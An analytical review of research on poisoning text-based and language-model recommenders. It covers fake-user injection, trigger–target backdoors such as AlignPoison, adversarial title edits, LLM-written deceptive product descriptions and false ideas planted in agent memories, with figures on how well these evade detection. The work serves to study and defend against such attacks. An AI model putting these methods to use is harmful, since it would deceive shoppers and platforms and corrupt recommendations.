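### An early test of mixing content with ratings

The idea that item content might reduce the effect of fake accounts predates language-model recommenders. *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (Mobasher and colleagues, 2007) simulated attacks on two standard methods: user-based, which matches people who give similar ratings, and item-based, which matches items that the same people rated similarly. Both were highly vulnerable to particular attacks, but the paper concluded that hybrid methods, which combine ratings with item content, might be more robust.

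Greg Linden described the work in a 2007 blog post, *Attacking recommender systems*. The tests used film ratings from GroupLens, a research group that runs a film recommendation site. Item-based methods did much better overall than user-based ones. The hybrid extended the item-based methods by combining similarity in ratings with similarity in content. Mobasher's *Secure Personalization* describes what the hybrid added as semantic knowledge about the items.

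An invented example shows why this could help. Suppose an obscure film and a hit have a rating similarity of 0.1, and fake accounts that praise both raise it to 0.9. If the films' content similarity is 0.2 and the hybrid weights the two measures equally, the combined similarity rises only from 0.15 to 0.55. Adding more fake accounts would raise the rating similarity further but would not change the content similarity.

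Modern text-based recommenders such as MoRec and Recformer don't have quite this protection. They learn from interactions how to use the text, so fake accounts can shift what they learn, whereas the 2007 hybrid's content similarity stayed fixed whatever users did. Their defence is that honest accounts outnumber fake ones.

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, an early paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, noted that content-based recommenders face a different attack, in which someone falsifies the content. One reader of Linden's post argued that systems based on similarity in the data itself are safe because users can't reach that data. This may be true when the data is the sound of a song, but sellers write their own product descriptions and can falsify them.

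### Recformer under four attacks

The most direct evidence that language-model recommenders resist fake users comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation* (2024). They ran four attacks on Recformer, which represents items only through their text. They used the same three Amazon categories as Zhao and colleagues, with the same numbers of users and items. Two of the attacks were random and bandwagon. The other two, Aush and Leg-UP, train neural networks to imitate real customers' profiles and had access to 20% of the training data.

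A randomly chosen tenth of all items served as targets. The table shows their average exposure in lists of 50.

| Attack on Recformer | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289% | 0.449% | 0.422% |
| Random | 0.295% | 0.402% | 0.422% |
| Bandwagon | 0.299% | 0.421% | 0.434% |
| Aush | 0.283% | 0.430% | 0.382% |
| Leg-UP | 0.299% | 0.416% | 0.423% |

None of the attacks raised exposure by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point, and on Beauty all four lowered it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional fake-user attacks are ineffective because these recommenders prioritize text. Rewriting the targets' titles had a far larger effect on the same model.

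Differences this small could be noise. Zhang and colleagues report two exposure values for fine-tuned Recformer on unpoisoned Sports data, 0.289% in this comparison and 0.261% in another. That gap is nearly three times the largest change any of the attacks caused on Sports.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the four attacks on TALLRec and CoLLM, but they report no such test for P5. TALLRec and CoLLM answer questions about one item at a time and can't easily rank a whole catalogue, so the researchers measured the average probability each model gave to a user wanting the target item. The attacks raised this average in some cases and lowered it in others. On Beauty, the random attack raised TALLRec's average from 5.7% to 8.5%, while Aush lowered it to 0.3%. On Toys, Aush raised CoLLM's average from 38% to 50%, and the random attack lowered it to 25%.

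Across the two models, three datasets and four attacks, the probability rose in 11 cases and fell in 13, so the attacks didn't reliably promote the targets. This doesn't show that the models ignored the false data, because their answers changed a great deal. The changes may have come from the fake users or from ordinary variation between rounds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning several times on clean data could settle which.

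This test has two other limitations. First, if a model becomes more likely to answer "yes" about every item, the target's probability rises without the target moving up anyone's list, so the change for non-target items matters as much as the change for targets. Second, neither model was a good recommender even before the attack, when both scored between 56 and 59 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Because they had learned little about what customers want, their results can hardly show that a model's knowledge protects it.

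### A hundred fakes for twelve hundred items

The larger problem with the Recformer result is how thinly the attackers spread their accounts. Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of fake users in the main comparison, but an appendix table makes it possible to work it out. There they vary the number of bandwagon fakes on the Toys data:

| Fake users | Share of real users | Average exposure of targets |
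|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.422% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.434% |
| 200 | 1.0% | 0.448% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 0.463% |
| 1,000 | 5.2% | 0.481% |

The row for 100 fake users has the same exposure and accuracy as the bandwagon row in the main comparison, so the main comparison almost certainly used 100. The Toys dataset has 11,924 items, and a tenth of them, about 1,192, are targets, so there would be about one fake user for every twelve targets.

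If each fake account promoted one target, more than 90% of the targets received no fake interactions. To give every target one, each account would have needed to interact with twelve targets, while the average real customer in this dataset has only seven or eight interactions in total. Zhao and colleagues used all 194 of their Toys accounts to promote a single item, about 2,300 times as many accounts per target.

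In the ridge model of an ID-based recommender, one fake record for a target with five honest records closes 14% of the gap between the target's score and the score the attacker wants. If only one target in twelve receives a fake, the average over all targets is about 1.2%. Putting 194 fakes on one target closes 97% of its gap. An ID-based recommender would also have looked robust in Zhang and colleagues' test, which did not include one.

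Averaging exposure across all the targets can also hide an attack's success. Each user's list has 50 places, so a random tenth of the catalogue will fill about five of them before any attack. This explains the clean average exposure of 0.422%, at which the 1,192 targets take up 5.0 places. With 1,000 fake users, they took up 5.7. That is a small gain for so many accounts, but the targets were competing with one another as well as with the rest of the catalogue, and a few could have gained a lot while the average hardly moved.

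The same data that suggests Recformer is immune to fake users is also compatible with it being quite easy to influence. Suppose each of the 100 fakes promoted a different target and the whole rise in average exposure went to those 100 items. Each target would have gained about 0.14 percentage points, or 28 real users per fake account. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues' 194 bandwagon fakes together gained their target roughly 12 users in lists of 20. This isn't a fair comparison, because the lists differ in length, Zhao and colleagues picked an unpopular target, and the rise from the first 100 fakes may be noise.

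The steady rise from 100 to 1,000 fakes is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that Recformer does learn from false interactions. The attacks in this test were also weak. Random and bandwagon fakes hardly changed SASRec's recommendations even when every fake account targeted the same item, and neither Aush nor Leg-UP tailored its fakes to Recformer. An equivalent of DDSP would use a text-based stand-in model to find the fake histories that change Recformer's weights most.

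### MoRec and UniSRec

Wang and colleagues, in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fake users. They ran the random and bandwagon attacks against MoRec and UniSRec on an Amazon Beauty dataset, promoting items that had almost no chance of being recommended. On both models, the items' exposure in 50-item recommendation lists rose with the number of fake accounts, and Wang and colleagues write that such attacks can greatly increase a target's visibility. However, they consider the attacks too costly to be practical, even with fake accounts at 0.1% of users.

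In that dataset, with 13,952 users, 0.1% is about 14 accounts. Zhao and colleagues treat 1% as a normal budget and cite other work that does the same. The two groups therefore differ by a factor of ten on how many fake accounts an attacker can use, and whether MoRec and UniSRec count as safe depends on which budget is assumed. Whatever accounts cost on a real platform, the experiment shows that text-only input did not stop crude fakes from working.

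The difference from Recformer could be due to the models, since MoRec and UniSRec have a separate sequence model and Recformer does not. The choice of targets is at least as likely to explain it. Items that start with almost no exposure have plenty of room to gain it, and targeting only a few of them avoids the dilution in Zhang and colleagues' design.

Wang and colleagues did not test the same fake users on an ID-based version of either model. Their experiment shows that text-based recommenders are vulnerable to fake users, but not whether they are less vulnerable than SASRec would have been to the same 14 accounts.

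Both papers use fake users mainly as a baseline for a new text-manipulation attack, so their authors have little reason to look for the strongest possible fakes. The fake users fail in one paper and cost too much in the other, and the text attack does better in both.

### Recommenders that read reviews

Gu and colleagues attacked both kinds of recommender with the same method and budget. They tested NMF and its neural version, NeuNMF, which use only ratings, and two "dual-tower" models, which combine item and user IDs with the text of customers' reviews. One dual-tower model merges the IDs and text early, and the other merges them late.

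The Agent4SR attack uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate fake customers. It analyses the target product, invents people who would plausibly like it, and has each of them choose, rate and review other products in keeping with their personality. These reviews mention features that the other products share with the target. The reviews contain nothing false about the products they describe, but a recommender that learns from the text may come to associate the target with those products' real buyers.

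The table shows the target's average exposure in lists of ten after the attack, next to the exposure any item would have if the lists were random.

| Dataset | Random lists | NMF | NeuNMF | Reviews, early merging | Reviews, late merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.28% | 18.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.63% |
| Automotive | 0.32% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| Pet supplies | 1.9% | 9.3% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

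The review-reading models recommended the targets far less often. On car products, they showed the targets about as often as chance would, even when the attacker controlled 5% of accounts. Gu and colleagues report exposures only after the attack, so we can't tell from the table how much the attack increased them.

They do report the change in the target's predicted rating, which avoids that problem. On books, Agent4SR raised this rating by 0.74 points under NMF, which uses only ratings, and by 0.20 and 0.12 points under the two models that read reviews. Across the three datasets, the shift was 1.5 to 16 times as large for the models that use only ratings. This is the best evidence from these experiments that text helps protect recommenders against fake users.

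Text is still only one of several differences between the two groups, because the rating-only models factorise a table of ratings and the review-reading models are neural networks. A model whose predictions all lie close to the average rating would also show a small shift, whether or not it read reviews. The review-reading models also keep their IDs. In the ridge model, adding IDs back exposes new items to fake users again, so if the review-reading models are resistant, that calculation doesn't explain why.

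Fake accounts can also falsify reviews, since anyone with an account can write one, while product descriptions come from the seller. When Gu and colleagues removed the written part of the attack on the books data and left only the ratings, exposure fell by about a third under the early-merging model, from 1.12% to 0.72%, and by less than a tenth under the late-merging model, from 0.63% to 0.58%.

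Agent4SR's fake users were also harder to detect than those of older attacks, both for a detection method trained on labelled fakes and for one that wasn't. Both methods used ratings, and Gu and colleagues left open whether a platform could recognise the reviews as machine-written.

Users with little history were the most affected. The target appeared more often for the least active fifth of real users than for users as a whole. This fits Van Roy and Yan's theorem, in which protection also grows with the length of a user's history.

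### Recommenders made of agents

AgentCF is a newer kind of recommender in which a language model simulates each user and each item and keeps a written memory for each one. After every interaction, the model adds a summary to the user's memory and revises the item's description. AgentCF has no item vectors for fake users to move, and the model's weights stay fixed, so everything the system learns about its customers is in these memories.

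In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how false content spreads through such a system. They used 100 users from MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings, and in the main experiments gave the attacker control of a quarter of the user and item agents. The attacker's agents carried made-up ideas, such as enthusiasm for an obscure theatrical genre. The researchers then used a second language model to judge how many of the remaining agents had taken up the idea in their memories.

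The experiments varied how many films each user considered at a time and how many films the catalogue contained. With a smaller catalogue, more users encounter each film.

| Films in catalogue | Honest users affected | Honest items affected |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22% | 48% |
| 100 | 32% | 63% |
| 50 | 30% | 77% |

Items became more vulnerable as more users shared them. In the ridge model, extra honest interactions protect an item, but a single contact can be enough to plant an idea in an agent's memory. If a quarter of users are compromised, an item that interacts with five users has about a 76% chance of encountering at least one attacker. Later honest contacts can remove the idea, and Hu and colleagues observed such recoveries, particularly among users.

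In this system, the attack was also weaker when the attacker controlled only user agents, the closest equivalent to fake accounts, than when it started from item agents. Content planted in user agents reached the items those agents dealt with but spread poorly to other users, whereas content planted in item agents reached users directly and then passed from them to other items.

The language model's training before it saw any film ratings seems to have helped here. Systems built on newer models were harder to attack, and Hu and colleagues suggest that better safety training and wider knowledge gave the agents more chances to correct false claims when they updated their notes. Rewriting the notes also repaired misspelled or oddly altered words, but it preserved false statements written in ordinary language. This is an example of dilution, but it depends on the model reading and rewriting the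 false content, and a recommender like MoRec does neither.

These figures don't measure how often the attacker's film was recommended, since an agent that has picked up an unusual preference may not recommend that film. A quarter of all agents is also a far larger share than any of the other experiments allowed the attacker, and the tests didn't compare AgentCF with an ID-based recommender. The experiment is most useful as a warning that results from trained recommenders may not apply to ones that learn by taking notes.

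### What a matched comparison would look like

None of these five studies runs the same attack on a text version and an ID version of one model. Researchers could run such a test with existing models by pairing MoRec with SASRec, or the text-only version of UniSRec with the version that adds IDs.

The training step from Zhao and colleagues' analysis gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose a frozen encoder gives each item $i$ a text vector $x_i$, and the platform trains one matrix that converts these into the vectors the recommender uses. A fake user $u$ chooses the target $t$ over a rejected item $n$. If we hold the users' history vectors fixed, one training step changes the target's lead over a competitor $j$, for a real user $v$, by

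$$\alpha\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(e_v\cdot e_u)\,\big[(x_t-x_n)\cdot(x_t-x_j)\big]$$

An ID-based recommender is the special case in which every $x$ is a one-hot vector, so the bracket equals 1 for any competitor other than $n$. If the text vectors have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of 0.8, the bracket equals 0.2, because training that raises the target's score raises its competitors' scores by almost as much. The attacker would need about five times as many such steps to gain the same lead.

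So text should slow the attack without stopping it, and slow it least for an item whose description is unlike the rest. The factor $e_v \cdot e_u$ appears in both designs, so an attacker benefits from writing fake histories that resemble those of real customers whether the recommender uses text or IDs. This is a reason to test the strongest attacks as well as random ones.

A fair test would need fake users designed separately for each version, using a stand-in model of the same type. Otherwise the text version might benefit from the kind of mismatch that reduced CLeaR's effect on CL4SRec by nine-tenths. The test would also need a few target items, some new and some established, whose exposure before the attack is known. Both versions would have to be retrained several times on clean data to measure how much exposure varies by chance.

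Comparing the two versions of UniSRec would be the most informative, since they differ only in whether each item has its own ID vector. If adding the IDs removed the resistance mainly for new items, as the ridge model predicts, the lack of IDs would probably explain the resistance. If both versions were equally resistant, something else in the model would have to explain it.

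## Experiments with fake users on recommenders that generate item codes

Recommenders such as TIGER and OneRec learn from users' histories which item codes follow which others. An attacker who can't change item text can therefore still add fake histories in which the target item's code comes right after another item's code.

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how much an attacker can achieve this way. (They are a different team from the one that attacked Recformer.) Their recommender follows the design of OneRec. On two Amazon datasets, industrial supplies and office products, it gives each item a three-token code based on the item's text, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, learns to continue sequences of these codes. The third dataset, MicroLens, consists of short videos, and its codes also reflect images and speech. The attacker could add fake histories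 but couldn't alter the item text, the codes or the prompts.

### A popular item before the target

The attack, a form of conditional promotion, aims to get a target item recommended to people who have just chosen one particular popular item, the trigger. A trigger can also be a phrase in an item's title, as in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025), but here it is a real item that many honest customers choose. Each target came from the least popular fifth of the catalogue and had its own trigger from the 20 most popular items.

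The simplest experiment compared two kinds of fake history. Both began with random items and ended with the target, but one had the trigger just before the target. Fakes made up 1% of the training histories. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the share of top-ten lists containing the target, for histories ending in the trigger.

| Dataset | Random items, then target | Random items, trigger, then target |
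|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.1 | 43.3 |
| Office | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| MicroLens | 1.3 | 9.8 |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other ways of choosing the earlier items and with a budget of 0.5%. Adding the trigger increased the gain in all 24 combinations of dataset, method and budget.

The model learned the invented pairs much better than it learned customers' real habits. After the strongest attack on the Industrial data, its top ten included the correct next item for 9% of ordinary histories and the attacker's item for at least 52% of histories ending in a trigger. Accuracy on ordinary histories was 8% before the attack, so a platform that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

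The budget is harder to compare with those of earlier experiments because it is a share of histories, not users. If each of the 36,619 training interactions in the Industrial data counts as one history, a 1% budget is about 370 fake users, or about 18 for each of at most 20 targets. The paper gives 7,694 users for its processed Amazon data, so 370 fake users would be nearly 5% of that number. If each user counts as one history, the budget is about 78 fake users, or about four per target.

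### Why 43 points is not 43% of users

Zhang and colleagues took real test histories that contained a trigger, cut them off at the trigger, and gave them to both a clean and a poisoned model. Their measure, which they call lift, is the difference between the two models in how often the target makes the list. Exposure, as Zhao and colleagues measured it for SASRec, counts all users. If a share $\mu$ of users have just chosen the trigger, the two are related by

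$$\text{change in exposure} = \mu \times \text{lift} + (1-\mu)\times g$$

where $g$ is the change in the target's hit rate among everyone else.

On MicroLens, each trigger appears about 300 to 500 times in the 37,842 interactions of clean training data. If about 1% of users have just watched a given trigger, a lift of 23 points among them adds only 0.23 points to exposure across all users. The best attack on SASRec reached 4.29% of all users on Amazon Beauty. The datasets and budgets differ, so neither the 23-point lift nor the gap in overall exposure shows which attack is stronger. A seller might still prefer the smaller audience if the trigger is a related product and its buyers are likely customers.

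Lift also leaves $g$ unknown. Zhang and colleagues point out that a positive lift doesn't prove the promotion is confined to triggered histories, and their accuracy figures for other histories don't show how often the target appeared there. For the same reason, the near-zero results for fake histories without a trigger don't prove that those fakes failed everywhere. They probably achieved little, as random fakes did against SASRec.

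### Choosing the rest of the history

The AlignPoison attack replaces the random items before the trigger with one or two chosen ones. The attacker first queries the recommender to find short openings after which it already ranks the trigger highly, and whose items it often recommends. The fake histories then resemble those of real users who go on to the trigger. On the Office data with a 0.5% budget, choosing openings by both criteria gave a lift of 16.6 points in the top three, compared with 11.2 using only the trigger's rank and 4.8 using only how often the items were recommended.

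The next table gives the lift in the top ten for every method with a trigger. The first figure in each cell is for a 0.5% budget and the second is for 1%.

| Items before the trigger | Industrial | Office | MicroLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9 → 43.3 | 15.0 → 33.5 | 11.3 → 9.8 |
| Popular (bandwagon) | 22.7 → 24.0 | 11.5 → 5.0 | 8.5 → 5.8 |
| Often chosen with the target | 16.0 → 24.0 | 6.0 → 6.0 | 9.1 → 5.0 |
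| Adapted from DDSP | 20.5 → 43.9 | 8.3 → 11.9 | 9.3 → 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | 36.7 → 52.4 | 21.5 → 33.9 | 23.2 → 23.0 |

Careful design of the fake histories helped most when there were few fake users. With 1% fake users on the Office data, AlignPoison did about as well as filling the histories with random items (33.9 against 33.5), and random items did much better than popular ones. This may be because, when the other items are random, only the trigger reliably comes before the target, so the model learns to associate the two. Popular items may also come before the target often enough to weaken that association.

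On MicroLens, doubling the budget didn't raise the top-ten lift for any of the five methods, and four of them did noticeably worse. AlignPoison's top-three lift rose from 17.8 to 21.0 points, but its lift stayed between 23 and 24 points for lists of 10, 20 and 50. This apparent ceiling could arise if the attack worked almost completely for some trigger–target pairs and not at all for others, which results for individual pairs would reveal. The other methods' declines may be due to chance, since the paper lists one random seed and no variation between training runs.

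Some of the weaker methods' results are also oddly regular. On the Industrial data at 1%, the popular-item and often-chosen-together attacks have identical lifts at all five list lengths. The attack adapted from DDSP is exactly 0.6 points above the random one for lists of 10, 20 and 50, at both budgets. Separately trained models would rarely agree so closely, so the ranking of these methods deserves little weight. The trigger's effect is much larger than any of these differences, but an independent replication would be valuable.

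Zhang and colleagues repeated the MicroLens test at 0.5% with Llama-3.2-1B in place of Qwen. AlignPoison's lift was 18.7 points, compared with 13.6 for random items before the trigger, so the vulnerability isn't unique to Qwen. But both are pretrained language models of similar size, so the result doesn't show whether pretraining made the attack easier or harder. Training the same network from random weights would test that. The answer isn't obvious, because the item codes aren't ordinary words that could have appeared in the model's pretraining data.

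The fakes were hard to detect. One detector starts with a few suspect accounts and flags others that share items with them. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest users, it caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fakes, about as many as random picking would. A second detector looked for unusual histories in the model's internal representations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.64 to 0.71 against AlignPoison and 0.88 to 0.94 against the popular-item attack, so AlignPoison's fakes were still somewhat detectable. Neither detector checks for the most obvious sign, an obscure item that suddenly starts to follow one bestseller.

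### Missing counter-evidence

One extra item plausibly makes so much difference because promotion to everyone competes with a large amount of honest data, while a rare pair of items faces almost no competing data.

A recommender that only counts which item follows which shows how this could work. In an example with round numbers close to those for MicroLens, honest users chose the trigger 400 times and the target three times, and the attacker adds 19 fake users. If the fakes don't use the trigger, they raise the target's total to 22 choices out of about 38,000, so it remains obscure, and each fake choice of the target follows a different item. If they do use it, all 19 choices follow the trigger. Real users went on from the trigger to many different videos, so if the tenth most common of these followed it only six times, the target enters the top ten for users who have just chosen the trigger.

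Real users chose something else after the trigger 400 times, which is evidence against the pair. Under the counting model, the target's chance of coming next would be only 19 in 419, or 4.5%. That is enough to get it onto the list, because real users' choices are divided among many items and the target only has to outrank the weakest item there. Likewise, in the ridge model, a separate weight for the trigger–target pair would be as easy to change as the weight of a new item with no customers.

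The experiments on generative recommenders have not tested the predictions that follow from this explanation. The same 19 fake users should have less effect if honest users nearly always go from the trigger to the same ten items, because honest users would then have chosen each of those items about 40 times. The number of fake users needed should depend on what follows the trigger and not directly on the size of the whole dataset. Similarly, in some language-model experiments, the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. Adding fake users should also never weaken the attack, which fits the Industrial results better than the MicroLens results.

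Counting also can't fully explain the results, because the items before the trigger would then make no difference, and on MicroLens, choosing those items with AlignPoison doubled the lift at 0.5%. But the argument doesn't depend on a language model or item text, so if it is right, ID-based recommenders should have the same weakness.

### Triggers on recommenders without text

At least one kind of recommender that uses no text does have it. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai studied features such as "people who viewed this also viewed", which recommend items that the same people visit together. In YouTube's published formula, the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is $w_{ij}/(w_i w_j)$, where $w_{ij}$ counts joint visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ count all visits to each item.

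Suppose an attacker adds $m$ fake joint visits to a target $t$ and another item, the anchor, which plays the part of the trigger. If $\rho$ is the share of visits to the last item on the anchor's list that also included the anchor, the target displaces that item when

$$\frac{m}{w_t+m} > \rho, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m > \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,w_t$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a target with 4 honest visits needs two fake visits, and a target with 4,000 needs just over 1,000. Honest visits to the target without the anchor are evidence against a link between the two items, and an obscure target has very few of them. YouTube excluded items below a minimum number of visits, so in practice an obscure target would need enough fake visits to reach that minimum.

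Yang and colleagues tried the attack on the live site and, within three weeks, got each of 20 target videos recommended alongside more than 200 others on average. More popular anchors needed more fake visits, because the videos already on their lists shared more visits with them. This agrees with the counting argument, in which the number of fake visits needed depends on the strength of the honest competition after the trigger.

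Attacks that link the target to another item also work on trained ID-based models. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, attacked a form of matrix factorisation and two neural recommenders. Their fake accounts choose the target together with an item that is easier to promote, so that the target shares in that item's gain. This beat a direct attack in all 24 combinations of dataset, model and budget in their main comparison. On Amazon books, with ten fake accounts (0.1% of users), the direct attack on matrix factorisation reached none of the targeted users, and the linked attack reached 1.14%. The published percentages move in steps of 0.095 percentage points, which implies about 1,050 targeted users, so 1.14% is about 12 people.

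Mao and colleagues counted everyone in the chosen group, including users who hadn't chosen the linked item. Their result therefore can't be compared with a lift of 43 points, and it comes from far fewer fake accounts. They also warn that always pairing the same two items can leave a detectable pattern. AlignPoison's two detectors weren't designed to find that pattern.

Other experiments show that ID-based models can learn conditional promotion, but they give the attacker control of training. In *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (2023), Wu, Xie and colleagues acted as a company that supplies shops with a pre-trained SASRec model. Using a shopping dataset, they tried to promote 300 items to users in their twenties. When the shop used both the model and the company's prompts (added inputs based on a user's profile) unchanged, the items' average exposure in top-ten lists was 3.3% for that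 age group and 0.07% for everyone else. The attack replaced the correct next item with one of the 300 items in about half of the relevant training examples, which an outsider with a few accounts could not do.

In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) promoted items on LightGCN with only one fake user. In 99% of cases, at least half of the intended audience saw the target item. But they trained the fake user jointly with the recommender, so the attacker had to control much more than one account.

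AlignPoison's experiments include no ID-based victim, so they can't show that generating item codes makes a recommender easier to poison. There is some reason to expect the reverse. *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?* (2026) compares SASRec, which is ID-based, with TIGER, which generates item codes, on unpoisoned data. It finds that SASRec is generally better at predicting item transitions it saw in training, while TIGER is better at combining known transitions into new ones. An attacker who inserts a trigger followed by a target adds that transition to the training data, so SASRec might learn it at least as well as TIGER.

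The test would be easy to run. Making fake histories from random items and a trigger doesn't require a stand-in model, so researchers could give the same histories to SASRec and the generative recommender without favouring either. They could then measure the lift after the trigger and the exposure across all users.

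## Experiments that change item text

On a text-based recommender, a seller can promote a product without fake accounts by editing its title or description. Researchers have raised exposure this way on MoRec, UniSRec, Recformer and several others, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 7% of users. Much of that variation depends on whether the attacker can test edits on the recommender before choosing one.

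### Swapping a few words

Zhang and colleagues, who tested fake users on Recformer, also ran what they describe as the first text attack on language-model recommenders. They edited the titles of a random tenth of all items after training. Two of their six methods did not use the recommender. One added words such as "excellent" and "popular" to the end of the title, and the other had GPT-3.5 rewrite the title to make it more attractive.

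The other four came from research on fooling text classifiers. They try small edits, check how many users would now see the item, and keep the edits that raise that number. DeepWordBug adds typos, PuncAttack inserts punctuation, and TextFooler and BertAttack replace words with similar ones.

The table shows the targets' average exposure in lists of 50. "Zero-shot" means Recformer as it was before fine-tuning on data from the shop.

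| Title | Sports, zero-shot | Sports, fine-tuned | Beauty, zero-shot | Beauty, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.282% | 0.261% | 0.458% | 0.432% |
| Positive words added | 0.242% | 0.219% | 0.389% | 0.390% |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | 0.293% | 0.263% | 0.583% | 0.356% |
| PuncAttack | 1.138% | 0.932% | 1.654% | 1.270% |
| DeepWordBug | 1.488% | 0.835% | 2.134% | 1.348% |
| BertAttack | 1.371% | 1.111% | 2.705% | 1.949% |
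| TextFooler | 1.547% | 1.074% | 2.844% | 1.886% |

On the zero-shot model, the average Sports target item was recommended to about 100 of the 35,598 users. After TextFooler changed three or four words of its text, it was recommended to about 550. Fine-tuning the model reduced this gain but left most of it. In the comparison with fake users, which used a slightly different pre-attack measurement, TextFooler raised exposure on the fine-tuned model from 0.289% to 1.074%.

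Making a title more appealing to people did little to raise the item's exposure. Adding praise lowered exposure in all four columns, and GPT-3.5's rewrites lowered it on the fine-tuned Beauty model. By contrast, changing "Little People" to "Little Inhabitants" in a toy's name raised its exposure from 1.1% to 7.0%, although Little People is a brand and the new name would puzzle customers. Recformer ranks items by comparing vectors, so a clumsy title can increase exposure if it moves the item's vector in the right direction. This fits the linear model, in which a change along the weights has a much larger effect than a random change to the text.

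Models that make recommendations from a written prompt may be easier to manipulate with persuasive text. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes an attack by Filandrianos and colleagues that adds sentences designed to exploit cognitive biases, such as a claim that the product is customers' most popular choice. Such sentences can raise or lower an item's exposure.

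The guided attacks also worked on TALLRec and CoLLM. On the Beauty dataset, TextFooler raised the average predicted probability that a user would want the target item from 5.7% to 17.2% for TALLRec and from 22.5% to 38.7% for CoLLM. Adding collaborative vectors to the prompt therefore didn't make CoLLM immune, though neither model was a good recommender even before the attack.

### How much help the attacker had

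Zhang and colleagues' attacks needed a lot of feedback. On the Toys data, TextFooler queried the fine-tuned Recformer about 87 times per title, and each query measured exposure across a random tenth of users. That is about 170,000 recommendation lists per title. A seller on a real platform can't see other customers' lists, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender would be difficult.

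This also makes their comparison between changing item text and adding fake users uneven. The text attack searched for better wording for each of the 1,192 Toys targets, using about 100,000 queries in total, while the fake-user attack had an average of only one account for every twelve targets. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that changing text is the more effective attack.

The exposure figures were probably measured with one item edited at a time. If all 1,210 edited Beauty items had competed together on the zero-shot model, an average exposure of 2.844% would mean that they filled about 34 of the 50 places in a typical list. Displacing that many other items would probably have changed the recommender's accuracy, but it hardly changed. If many sellers used the attack at once, each would therefore gain less exposure than the table shows.

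Edited titles carried over only between recommenders built on the same language model. TALLRec and CoLLM both use LLaMA, and titles tuned on one helped on the other in all six tests. Recformer uses a different model, and in all twelve tests between it and the other two, the edited titles did worse than the originals. On the Sports dataset, titles tuned on TALLRec cut the items' exposure on Recformer from 0.198% to 0.086%.

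*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes malicious texts as transferable across recommenders and tasks, but these results support this claim only when the backbone is the same. A seller who guesses the backbone wrongly could make their product harder to find. Guessing correctly would be easier if many platforms used the same few open models.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct spelling, grammar and odd word choices in the edited titles. On zero-shot Recformer, this removed 77% to 94% of the exposure gained through typing errors and punctuation, but only 3% to 35% of the gain from word swaps. Swaps are harder to spot because the new words, such as "Inhabitants", are spelled correctly. In the toy example, GPT-3.5 kept "Little Inhabitants" and rewrote the rest of the title.

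### Imitating popular products

In *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, Wang and colleagues argue that sellers don't need to keep edits small, because they normally control the whole description and can replace it. Their attack, TextSimu, finds popular items whose text resembles the target's, extracts the words that recur in their descriptions, and has a language model rewrite the target's description to match. Several copies of the model, each with a different persona, write their own versions, then merge and revise them using limited feedback on whether the recommender now shows the item more often.

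Wang and colleagues compared TextSimu with older attacks on four recommenders that use no item IDs, choosing unpopular items as targets. The table gives the top-50 hit ratio on their Beauty data, where random lists would show any given item to 0.54% of users. ZESRec is another sequence model that represents items by their descriptions. "Guided word edits" is Wang and colleagues' implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method. ATR-2FT, from Oh, Verma and Kumar's *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024), trains a small language model to write descriptions that the recommender ranks highly.

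| Attack | MoRec | ZESRec | UniSRec | Recformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Text copied from a random item | 0.22% | 0.34% | 0.46% | 0.64% |
| Guided word edits | 0.46% | 0.68% | 1.03% | 2.94% |
| ATR-2FT | 0.87% | 0.97% | 3.14% | 5.88% |
| TextSimu | 2.81% | 3.15% | 5.11% | 7.42% |

If the hit ratio is a share of the 13,952 users, TextSimu reached about 390 users on MoRec and 1,035 on Recformer. Its hit ratios were lower on an office-products dataset with 22 times as many items, at 0.88% on MoRec and 1.25% on Recformer. But random lists there would show an item to only 0.025% of users, so the hit ratio on Recformer was still 50 times what chance would give.

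Every attack in the table became more effective from left to right, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models' increasing emphasis on text. They don't measure that emphasis separately, but the explanation is plausible because MoRec has a separate sequence model and Recformer doesn't. If it is right, relying on text makes a recommender more vulnerable to changes in item text, even though it should make fake users less effective.

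TextSimu doesn't need a highly capable language model. The main results came from GPT-4o mini, but the attack reached 6.43% on Recformer with Gemma-2B, a much smaller open model.

The rewriting can also make a description untrue. In Wang and colleagues' example, the target is an ordinary lavender soap and the reference is a luxury French one. The final text calls the ordinary soap handcrafted and says it is made with a "quad-milling process", which appears in the French soap's description but not in the ordinary soap's original one. Some of the gain may therefore come from describing a different product. Customers could discover the false description, and a platform could punish it.

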